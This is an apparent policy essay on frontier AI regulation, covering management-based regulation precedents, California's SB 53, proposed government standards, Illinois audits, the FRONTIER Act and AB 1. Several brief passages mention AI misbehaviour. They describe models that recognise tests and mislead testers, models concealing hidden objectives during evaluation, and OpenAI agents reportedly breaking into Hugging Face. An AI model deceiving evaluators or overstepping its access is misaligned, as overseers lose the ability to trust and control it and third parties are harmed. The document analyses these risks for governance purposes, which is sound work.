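Laws built on companies' own safety plans are much older than frontier AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies regulation by the stage of a firm's work that it targets. A government can tell a factory which filter to install (technology-based regulation). It can limit the factory's pollution and let the factory choose how to meet the limit (performance-based regulation). Or it can require the factory to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them (management-based regulation).

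Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation makes most sense when regulators can't cheaply measure the outcome they care about, and when firms differ so much, or change so quickly, that no single technology suits them all. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one proves little about whether a company was careful, and a precaution that works on one model may fail on the next.

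But frontier AI involves far fewer companies than their examples did. Only a handful develop frontier models, while the federal standard on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities, far too many for officials to study one by one. Coglianese and Lazer say that approving plans in advance is more practical when a regulator has few sites to cover, and more useful when it's unclear what a good plan looks like. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI. Their analysis therefore supports having companies write the plans, but it gives less support to California's decision to let those plans take effect without anyone's approval.

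The closest precedent may be food safety. Inspectors used to check meat by looking at it and smelling it, a method known as "poke and sniff", which can't detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. A plant lists what could go wrong at each stage of production. It then finds the critical control points, where it can remove or reduce a hazard, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature for a cooking step. The plant also writes down how it will monitor each limit and what it will do if the process misses it, and it keeps records for inspectors. A safety framework has much the same parts, with capability thresholds in place of temperature limits.

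Compliance was poor at first. Coglianese and Lazer report that the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete. USDA inspectors worked in the plants all the time, but they lacked the expertise to judge a plant's plan and could only check whether the plant followed it. At two of the largest inspection offices, officials said it could take up to five more years to review every plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which ran a similar programme for fish, visited each processor about once a year. In about half of its inspections, the production line it had chosen wasn't running, so inspectors only read the paperwork.

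Even so, the food seems to have become safer. The USDA compared meat from before and after the new system and found that Salmonella became about 10–60% less common, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer point out that such a comparison can't rule out other causes. The USDA also set its own limits for Salmonella and E. coli, so the improvement doesn't show what the plans could achieve on their own.

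Fruit juice provides better evidence. After illnesses linked to fresh juice, the FDA asked in 1997 for comments on requiring HACCP for some or all juice products, and it issued the final rule, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)*, in 2001. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, applied difference-in-differences to illness data from 1998 to 2008, comparing the change in the group affected by the rule with the change in a group it didn't cover. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 juice-related illnesses a year.

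However, the juice rule also contained a firm standard. Processors had to cut the most resistant germs 100,000-fold, which in practice meant pasteurisation or something equivalent, according to a National Food Processors Association statement carried by the trade publication Just Food. The association had wanted the FDA to go further and require such treatment for all juice, which it believed would work better than HACCP alone. So the best result among these examples comes from combining company plans with a number that the government set, while SB 53 has only the plans.

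California could not simply have added a numerical safety standard. Microbiologists can count germs before and after treatment, but nobody can yet measure a 100,000-fold reduction in the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon. A law can also be specific about what a plan must cover, however. The federal rules on chemical accidents require written instructions for normal operation, emergency shutdown, restarting afterwards and several other situations. California could, for example, have specified which versions of a model a company must test and at what points in development, without deciding what score is too high.

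Coglianese and Lazer also identify a central problem with the expertise argument. Companies are most useful for finding hazards that inspectors would miss, but they can also hide those hazards most easily. A food plant has little reason to list a danger that is expensive to fix and that no inspector is likely to notice. Similarly, an AI company might find an alarming capability that no outsider has thought to test for. One critic of HACCP complained that without whistleblower protections, firms had little reason not to falsify their records. SB 53 includes such protections, which help, but they still depend on an employee being willing to take the risk of reporting.

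*Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash, 2005) concluded that requirements like these can improve environmental performance, but probably not by enough, or reliably enough, for society to depend on them as its main protection.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Knowing a lot about a model helps a company estimate the chance that it will cause harm, but doesn't settle how much harm other people should have to accept. Suppose everyone agrees that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, which makes the expected cost to society $1 billion. Suppose also that the release is worth $600 million, half to the company and half to its users. On these made-up numbers, society should reject the release.

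The company, however, can't lose more than it is worth, so if it is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is $100 million. Its share of the benefit is $300 million, so releasing the model leaves it $200 million ahead. The company and the public disagree about the release even though they agree on every technical fact. More expertise wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it comes from who gets the benefits and who bears the losses. This is a version of the premise about incentives that Schuett and colleagues accept.

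Governments often make this kind of decision in fields where companies know more. Builders understand construction better than legislators do, but California's building code limits the height of a household step to 7.5 inches. Bommasani and colleagues use building codes as an example of very prescriptive rules that work well, and note that homes still "get built every day". They also say that developing those rules took a lot of trial and error. Frontier AI has had only a few years of trial and error, and some of the errors could be catastrophic.

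The best reply for defenders of company frameworks is that no one knows the numbers in the example, such as whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. A legislature that set a limit in those terms therefore couldn't check whether a company had met it. This seems right about numerical limits but is less convincing about thresholds in words. OpenAI's biology threshold, for example, describes how much a model would help a novice and contains no probability. A legislature or an agency could adopt that threshold, or a stricter one, and still leave the company to design the test. People who want government standards build on this point.

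OpenAI's handling of Astra also shows that the company that knows a model best may still not know enough about it. OpenAI promised a halt at the Critical level before it knew which safeguards would be enough, and at first it couldn't tell whether Astra had reached that level. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep the law flexible about methods, and also a reason to have someone with no commercial stake review the company's decision.

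### What governments can check for themselves

The claim that regulators lack expertise and access dates from 2024, when it was already becoming less true of national governments. By then, as Schuett and colleagues note, Britain had turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States had set up a similar institute within its standards agency, NIST. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. So government staff can run serious tests of frontier models, at least when a company gives them access. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, as the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

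But neither institute enforces SB 53, and the law assigns no routine testing to California's own agencies. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested that states could use the infrastructure and expertise of national institutes for standardised evaluations. The Office of Emergency Services has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, who support the law, wrote in November 2026 that California still had to strengthen its evaluation system.

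Outside evaluators such as METR add to what governments can do, though they also depend on companies for access. Interest in them is growing quickly. In *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) reported for the news site CalMatters that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

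Access matters more as models become harder to test. A model that recognises a test can mislead government testers as easily as company testers. But the company can compare a strange result with what it knows about the model's training, as OpenAI did when it doubted Astra's perfect score. An outsider usually has to ask the company for that information.

By late 2026, governments still seem poorly placed to invent the best safety methods, but they have become better at judging methods developed by others. There is still a good case against writing detailed test protocols into a statute, and a much weaker one for giving regulators no say over a poor framework, especially with so few companies to watch. Schuett and colleagues expected regulation to become more rule-based as governments gained expertise, but SB 53 sets no date or trigger for that shift, so California's legislature would have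 to pass another law.

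## The case for standards set by government

Suppose a company tests its new model and finds that it can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. SB 53 requires the company to summarise the result in its transparency report and take any precautions that its framework promises. If the framework doesn't promise any, SB 53 doesn't stop the company from releasing the model.

In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step but didn't want Congress to copy it, partly because the law doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market.

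ARI also objected that the law requires no particular level of safety. It says a large company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. This probably overstates the case a little, since a framework has to address all ten listed matters, but the basic objection holds. ARI notes that even Governor Newsom, who signed the bill, said it "does a little, not enough".

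ARI also objects that SB 53 provides no systematic checks on compliance and lets no agency change which developers the law covers or what a framework must include. Nor does the law give officials emergency powers if they learn that a catastrophe is about to happen. Agencies' inability to update the rules matters less in California, where legislators pass hundreds of bills a year, than it would under a federal law, which Congress can take years to amend even when most people agree on the change.

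In 2026 ARI turned these objections into a proposal, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It accepts that the companies have the deepest expertise and that this expertise should inform federal rules, but argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them. That September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked Senate leaders to make government-set standards a minimum requirement of any federal law.

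This answers the expertise argument well, because a regulator can learn from companies without letting them make the final decision. The federal government was already making some of these decisions. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) criticizes officials for regularly preventing releases without specifying their criteria. Companies that dislike written standards might still prefer them to restrictions based on unstated criteria.

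### Three kinds of standard

Consider again the developer that releases a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 clearly penalises the company only for a broken promise, case (a). A substantive standard could also reach case (b), the withdrawn promise, and case (c), where the company never made one:

| Standard | What the state has to prove | What it newly catches |
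|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | A careful developer would have run the test | (b) and (c) |
| Ban on unreasonable risk | Releasing this model creates too great a risk of severe harm | (b) and (c), if the model is dangerous enough |
| Minimum measure set by an agency | The company did not run the required test | (b) and (c) |

A duty of reasonable care requires a company to take the precautions that a reasonable company would take in its position. The duty comes from negligence law and has hundreds of years of precedent, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* points out. An earlier version of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, required "reasonable assurance" instead. According to the article, that standard was probably stricter but less well established in law, so the change to reasonable care likely made the bill less rigorous and more predictable.

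Under this duty, the company in case (b) would gain nothing by rewriting its framework the day before release, because the duty doesn't depend on the framework. In case (c), the state could argue that reasonable care includes biology tests, citing competitors that promise them in the frameworks SB 53 makes companies publish. The company could reply with experts who think reviewing the training data was enough, and the court would have to decide between the two sides.

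A ban on unreasonable risk applies to the model itself. *SB 1047* would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but later amendments removed it. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also required "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk. Under that text, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a release before anyone got hurt. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times those in the amended Act.

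This ban would close the gap that ARI highlighted. A company that ran the test, got an alarming result and released the model without safeguards would very likely violate it. But the ban would not cover a company that skipped the test and happened to have built a harmless model, even if the company had promised to run the test. If the model was dangerous, the state would have trouble proving it, because the best evidence would have been the results of the test that the company never ran. New York's original text addressed part of this problem by requiring developers to describe their testing procedures in detail, and to record their tests and results well enough for outsiders to repeat them.

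The simplest rule to enforce is an agency order to run a specific test. For example, the agency might require every large developer to test, before release, whether a version of its model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests can help with biological weapons. The company would then violate the rule in all three cases, and the state would not need to prove that the model was dangerous or that other companies were more careful. But the rule would cover only the dangers the agency had thought of, and a company could run the test badly unless the agency also specified what counts as a good test.

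ARI's blueprint combines an agency's minimum standards with frameworks that companies still write. Each framework would have to cover five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

In each area, the company would have to explain why its tests are sufficient and set thresholds at which it must respond. A regulator would periodically revise the minimum, using companies' published commitments, independent research, and technical analysis from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If one company showed that a stronger precaution was feasible, the regulator could require it of every company.

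The blueprint would also let senior officials halt development or use of a model in an emergency. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI would apply the whole system to developers that have started training a model at 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These thresholds would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which California counts as small.

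Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would go further. In the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), she calls for experts at NIST to write measurable standards and for developers not to release covered models until an independent audit confirms that they meet those standards. Auditors should then notice the missing biology test before release, whereas California would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower.

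### Why a company might promise less

If the law holds companies only to their own promises, every additional promise gives a company another way to break the law. Suppose two equally competent companies each have a 2% chance of failing to keep any particular promise during a release, and the failures are independent. The company that makes 50 specific promises has about a 64% chance of breaking at least one, compared with about 10% for the company that makes 5. The company with more promises probably takes more precautions, but it has much more legal exposure.

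SB 53's fines are too small to give a large developer a strong reason to delete promises from its safety framework. But a finding that the company violated a safety law could damage its reputation or help people who sue it over something else, so its lawyers would have good reason to prefer promises that are easy to keep.

There is some evidence that companies think this way. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on its findings and describes the legal document as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding precautions attached to them. Anthropic says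 the legal document evolved from practices it had followed for years and explains its approach to mitigations. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can explain its approach to precautions without committing to any particular one.

OpenAI also keeps a separate document for legal compliance. These choices are what one would expect if legal promises are riskier than voluntary ones, though a company might have other reasons to keep a legal document short. They don't show that either company became less careful.

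A minimum standard would remove part of the incentive to promise less, because a company couldn't reduce its legal risk by deleting a precaution that the law requires anyway. Companies would still be safer promising less beyond that minimum. A duty of reasonable care might weaken the incentive further, since a company that promised very little could still be liable for doing too little.

Strict thresholds can also make companies reluctant to admit that a model has reached one. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Reaching a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

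A government threshold that applied to every developer would help with the competitive part of the problem. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause partly because other companies hadn't matched it. GovAI argues that if competition keeps any company from being careful alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. But a company would still lose money by announcing that it had reached a government threshold, so as long as it judges its own results, it has a reason to judge them generously.

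SB 53's ban on misleading statements may also discourage openness. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This seems like a smaller problem, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The ban probably affects interviews and blog posts more than the required reports.

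### Whether anyone can write a good standard yet

The most common objection to government standards is that nobody knows enough to write a sound technical standard. Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules may be a strength for this reason. Gallagher thinks he is probably right that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but points out that companies aren't the only alternative. In American accounting, a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and companies have to follow the standards.

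Ball's argument has much less force against a duty of reasonable care than against a detailed test protocol, because such a duty contains no technical details and can demand more as knowledge improves. The argument is also weak where good practice already exists. Stelling and colleagues note that when some companies publish detailed thresholds or hire outside auditors, that is evidence against the claim that such commitments are impractical or premature. An agency could start by requiring the weaker companies to do what the better ones already do.

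For some risks, there is little good practice to copy. A duty of reasonable care doesn't solve this problem, because a judge would have to decide what a careful company does about a danger that experts barely understand. Centuries of precedent on what "reasonable" means in general don't establish how long a company should test a model for signs of deception.

Early rules could also lock in bad practice. In 2024, an agency looking for a model might well have copied Anthropic's policy, which specified precautions for future levels of capability. According to GovAI, Anthropic stopped specifying them so far ahead in February 2026 because it had come to see this as "overly rigid". An agency that had adopted the old policy would now be enforcing a scheme that Anthropic had partly abandoned. GovAI also thinks that today's frameworks will have to change as capabilities grow, and warns the industry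 against settling on one approach too early.

But Anthropic justified the new policy mainly by saying that its competitors hadn't accepted the same burdens. That reason would have been much weaker if the government had imposed the old policy on Anthropic and its competitors alike. The example shows that detailed rules can become outdated quickly, and that voluntary commitments can fail for reasons unrelated to their technical quality.

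To keep rules from going out of date, ARI proposes regular reviews and a nine-year limit on the whole system, after which Congress would have to renew it. A regulator could relax a technical requirement only if the public's margin of safety stayed at least as high. This would stop companies from lobbying for weaker rules at each review, but nobody can yet measure that margin well, so a regulator might keep a useless test because it couldn't prove that dropping it was safe. The risk of locking in bad practice is a good reason to let an agency replace tests quickly, but it doesn't seem like a good reason to have no minimum standard.

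### Negligence law and public pressure

Where SB 53 sets no substantive standard, companies still have to obey other laws. If a company carelessly releases a dangerous model and someone gets hurt, the victim can sue for negligence. So the company in case (c) isn't free to ignore biological risks, even if SB 53 doesn't address its missing test.

A negligence claim normally has to wait until someone suffers harm. The victim also has to show that the company's carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult if a terrorist used the model along with textbooks and other tools. And a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. A statutory duty of care would let the state act before anyone is injured. It also wouldn't have to replace ordinary law, since New York's original text explicitly left other legal duties and remedies in place.

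The best evidence for this reply is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). OpenAI says that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the hack.

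If Bonta wins, California will have something close to a substantive standard without passing a new law. But judges would develop it one lawsuit at a time, and developers would learn what it required only after they had acted. The state also didn't sue until almost four months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Ordinary law therefore weakens the claim that companies face no outside standard, but it doesn't yet provide a reliable way to stop a dangerous release.

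The other reply is that publication exposes weak frameworks. Regulators can use published frameworks to find gaps that need new rules, as Stelling and colleagues point out, and investors can use them to assess a company's exposure to AI risk. This already works to some extent. Gallagher was able to compare Anthropic's legal document with its voluntary policy because both were public.

But even when a weak promise is exposed, the Attorney General can't make the company strengthen it. Readers also can't tell from a framework whether its precautions work. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticises SB 53 for requiring companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they prevent harm. It says the approach wouldn't have prevented Chernobyl but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". That is too dismissive, since companies can be penalised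 for false descriptions, and legislators can use accurate ones. Still, publicity works slowly, and it works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety.

### What a test can't establish

Many of these standards rely on tests, and a test mostly shows how a model behaves during the test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such evidence can't support some of the most important safety claims. Suppose one model has no hidden objective, and another has one but conceals it whenever it might be under test. Both could give the same answers, so an examiner couldn't tell from the answers which model has the hidden objective.

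Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, and can support limited claims about bias or about robustness to particular inputs. But tests are much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden objective or won't deceive its developer.

Evidence from inside a model might help. Seth and Sankarapu describe research on linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In realistic tests of concealment, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the tests required access to model internals that independent examiners don't have under current laws. Probes can also mislead, because a probe may predict deception in an experiment without detecting what causes it elsewhere. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose voluntary trials of these methods, and want governments to ask for narrower claims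 if the trials fail.

The paper puts SB 53 in its worst category, for laws that presume more access than outside examiners have. This seems unfair to the law's legal duties, which mostly require a company to describe its approach and report the assessments it made. The company never has to prove that its model has no hidden objective. The criticism still weakens the case for relying on publication, because the public may take clean test results as stronger evidence than they are.

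The argument also weakens the case for government standards, and how much depends on who has to prove what. Under a ban on unreasonable risk, the state would have to show that a model was dangerous, and might lose because the model had behaved well in every test. Under a system like Cantwell's, the auditor would have to confirm that a model met a standard on loss of control. If that standard required proof that the model had no hidden objectives, an honest auditor could never approve a release, and a less careful one might approve it on weak evidence.

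A requirement to run the biology test holds up fairly well against this criticism, as long as the regulator doesn't treat a reassuring result as proof of safety. So do requirements for precautions that don't depend on trusting the model, such as protecting its weights from theft or monitoring what it does inside the company. An agency can require those without determining whether the model has a hidden objective.

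## The case for outside auditors

Companies could keep writing their own safety frameworks while independent experts check them. Supporters of this compromise want to use what developers know without taking their word for it. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, as Johnson reported.

The experts could do a compliance audit, which checks whether a company followed its framework, or an adequacy review, which checks whether following it would reduce the risk enough. Only an adequacy review supplies a substantive standard, because someone outside the company has to decide how much protection is enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the difference to marking an essay. A professor can quickly see whether the student answered the question,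 but judging the arguments takes much longer.

If the developer that released a model without a biological-weapons test had promised to run one, a compliance auditor would ask for the results and find none. If the developer had never promised the test, the auditor could honestly report that it had kept all its promises. An adequacy reviewer could object in both cases.

### Illinois requires a compliance audit

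Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law made Illinois the first state to require audits, which lawmakers in California and New York had removed from their own bills, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

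From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the act's section on frameworks (DLA Piper 2026, quoting the act). A company that becomes large after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. The section covers the same ten matters as SB 53, so the auditor checks whether the framework addresses all ten and whether the company followed it.

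The engrossed text of the bill, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, shows how the audit is meant to work. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

- The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- The auditor must be competent, and must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
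- The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", explaining any material deviation and assessing the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A company that doesn't get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, or up to $3 million for a later one.

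Cooley (2026), another law firm, writes that AI audits involve verifying whether a company's precautions work. This seems to go further than the engrossed text, which doesn't require the auditor to judge whether a threshold is too high or a safeguard too weak. Even the auditor's recommendations are about how the company could comply better. The law does require a framework to describe how the company reviews whether its precautions are adequate, but an auditor can confirm that a review took place without agreeing with its conclusion.

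The audit still fixes a weakness of SB 53, under which California might learn about a skipped test only from a whistleblower. In Illinois, an outside auditor has to check every year. But a company that skips a test in February and releases the model in March could have millions of users before the audit report arrives.

Compliance audits could also worsen the problem of vague promises. An auditor who checks every promise makes each one riskier, so the company's lawyers have more reason to prefer a few general ones. An adequacy review would discourage this, because the reviewer could reject a framework that promised too little.

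### Dean Ball's private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that private bodies, rather than a government agency, should judge whether AI companies' safety measures are adequate. The government would authorise and oversee several of these bodies, and companies could choose to submit to one. The body would check that the company met a heightened standard of care. In return, the company would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits over injury or damage) when a customer misused its models.

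The idea is slightly older than Ball's paper. King traces it to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" in which the government sets the objectives and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

Ball argues against a single central regulator partly because AI capabilities become widely available so quickly. By the paper's estimate, algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year while computing also got cheaper, so a capability that is expensive today could cost a tenth as much within about 12 months. Many more people, including malicious ones, could then use it. Ball doubts that traditional regulation or standard-setting can adapt quickly enough.

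Regulating individual models is also a problem, because developers change them almost weekly and some legal thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from further training after the main run. Ball would therefore regulate the company as a whole, including its research practices and internal use of models.

Ball's strongest point is probably that nobody yet knows which method of oversight works best. A single agency has to pick one method, and a bad choice affects everyone. If several private bodies try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance, the government can see which of them do well. Ball also thinks a central regulator would be a poor choice because of how political and economic interests shape what an agency does.

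The government still has to decide which private bodies deserve a licence. If officials know too little to judge a safety framework, they may also know too little to judge its reviewers. Comparing reviewers would help, since officials could ask why one approved a framework that another would have rejected. But the usual way to judge a private certifier is by what happened to the products it approved, and catastrophes are too rare for officials to learn much this way.

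California has already adopted part of the idea. Ball wrote the paper while affiliated with Fathom, among other organisations. Fathom also sponsored SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, and hoped to become one of the private bodies the bill would create, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed the bill.

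By spring 2026, SB 813 had a state commission overseeing "independent verification organizations", and companies could choose whether to participate, according to slides from the reading group AI Among Humans. The commission would decide whether each organisation's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". Newsom signed the bill in September 2026. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Registered auditors must describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to assess them, according to the bill's text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

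### The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge adequacy

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in 2026. It keeps Ball's licensed private bodies but makes them compulsory for the biggest companies. King, who wants Congress to pass it, describes three levels of duty:

| Developer | Size, over the preceding three years | Outside check |
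|---|---|---|
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on development | A licensed verifier judges whether the framework, governance and precautions are adequate |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on development | An auditor certifies that the company follows its framework |
| Any other frontier developer | No minimum | None, but it must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |

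A very large developer would choose its own verifier from those that the Department of Commerce had licensed. The verifier would see the company's full operations and records. Every six months, it would send its findings to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company couldn't soften a report before the government saw it. An auditor for a large developer, by contrast, would need only basic competence, not a licence.

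Under this system, a very large company that had never promised a biology test could fail its review. The standard is whether its practices achieve "acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk, and Congress would let the department and the verifiers decide most of what "acceptable" means. This makes the law flexible, but two verifiers could reasonably disagree about the same framework, and the company would choose between them.

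The consequences of a bad review are also less clear. King writes that the department would set licensing criteria and intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model's development or use. A framework can be inadequate long before any danger is imminent, so on this description a bad review would give officials a well-informed warning but might not stop a release.

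King finds two gaps in the bill's coverage. A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so one that had spent far more than $10 billion but had no revenue yet would not count as very large. King would make either test sufficient. The bill also defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold and lets the Under Secretary raise the number but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law could fail to cover those models. King suggests also letting a model qualify by its scores on authoritative benchmarks.

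### AB 1 would have the state assign the evaluators

California may go further than either of these designs. Johnson reported that in September 2026 Governor Newsom assembled experts to advise on whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced AI companies, and on what counts as an adequate audit. On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would revise and rename SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who strongly supports the bill, describes it in *RTFB* as carrying out recommendations from the Newsom administration's report.

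Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) sets out the main changes to SB 53:

- **Evaluators:** the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers.
- **Risk assessments:** developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.
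- **Incidents:** the law would cover losses of control like those of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- **Emergency orders:** the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information about it.
- **Coverage:** a developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue.

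Mowshowitz says the bill would also lower the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and treat self-improving AI as a source of catastrophic risk. Bauer-Kahan says that it is unclear whether SB 53 required anyone to report the Hugging Face incident, and that much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports.

Part of AB 1 is a substantive standard. The law itself requires companies to assess a model for catastrophic risk, so a company couldn't avoid this duty by leaving it out of its framework. The embedded evaluators would make the duty easier to enforce. An evaluator in the building can notice before a release that the biology team has run no tests, while an Illinois auditor might discover it a year later. Schuett and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024.

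AB 1 has powerful backers. Mowshowitz lists the Speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas, as a co-author and Attorney General Rob Bonta as a co-sponsor, and reports support from individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the legislature has only just received the bill, and Mowshowitz expects it to need technical fixes. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, could also block it by overriding new state laws on third-party auditing.

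### Auditors who need their clients

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract. The engrossed text doesn't require companies to change auditors periodically, and it doesn't specify whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

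The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the ordinary system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

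For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The more honest audits also led the plants to cut their pollution.

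This result supports AB 1's choice to have the state assign evaluators rather than let companies choose them. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeated measurements.

Measurements are also much easier to repeat in Gujarat, where anyone with the right equipment can take another reading from a chimney. A second AI auditor could similarly check the logs to confirm that a company had run a promised test. An adequacy review is harder to check, because two honest experts might disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough, and a lenient reviewer can always claim that the disagreement is an honest one. So the conflict of interest is probably most dangerous in the kind of review that is most useful.

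The small number of AI companies makes this worse. An audit firm that earned equal fees from five developers would lose 20% of its income if one left, while an accounting firm with a thousand equal clients would lose 0.1%.

King replies that verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have reputations to protect, since no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. This is only partly reassuring, because developers would also like a verifier that is quick, cheap and easily satisfied. King's better reply is that the Department of Commerce could take away the licence of a verifier that did biased or shoddy work. A verifier that could lose its whole business has much less reason to do a favour for one client.

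That threat works only if the department can recognise shoddy work. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could help by supplying shared test methods or repeating some of the verifiers' tests. An earlier draft of the federal bill authorised $100 million a year for it. King would fund it generously but doesn't think the money has to come through the FRONTIER Act.

### Finding the people and giving them access

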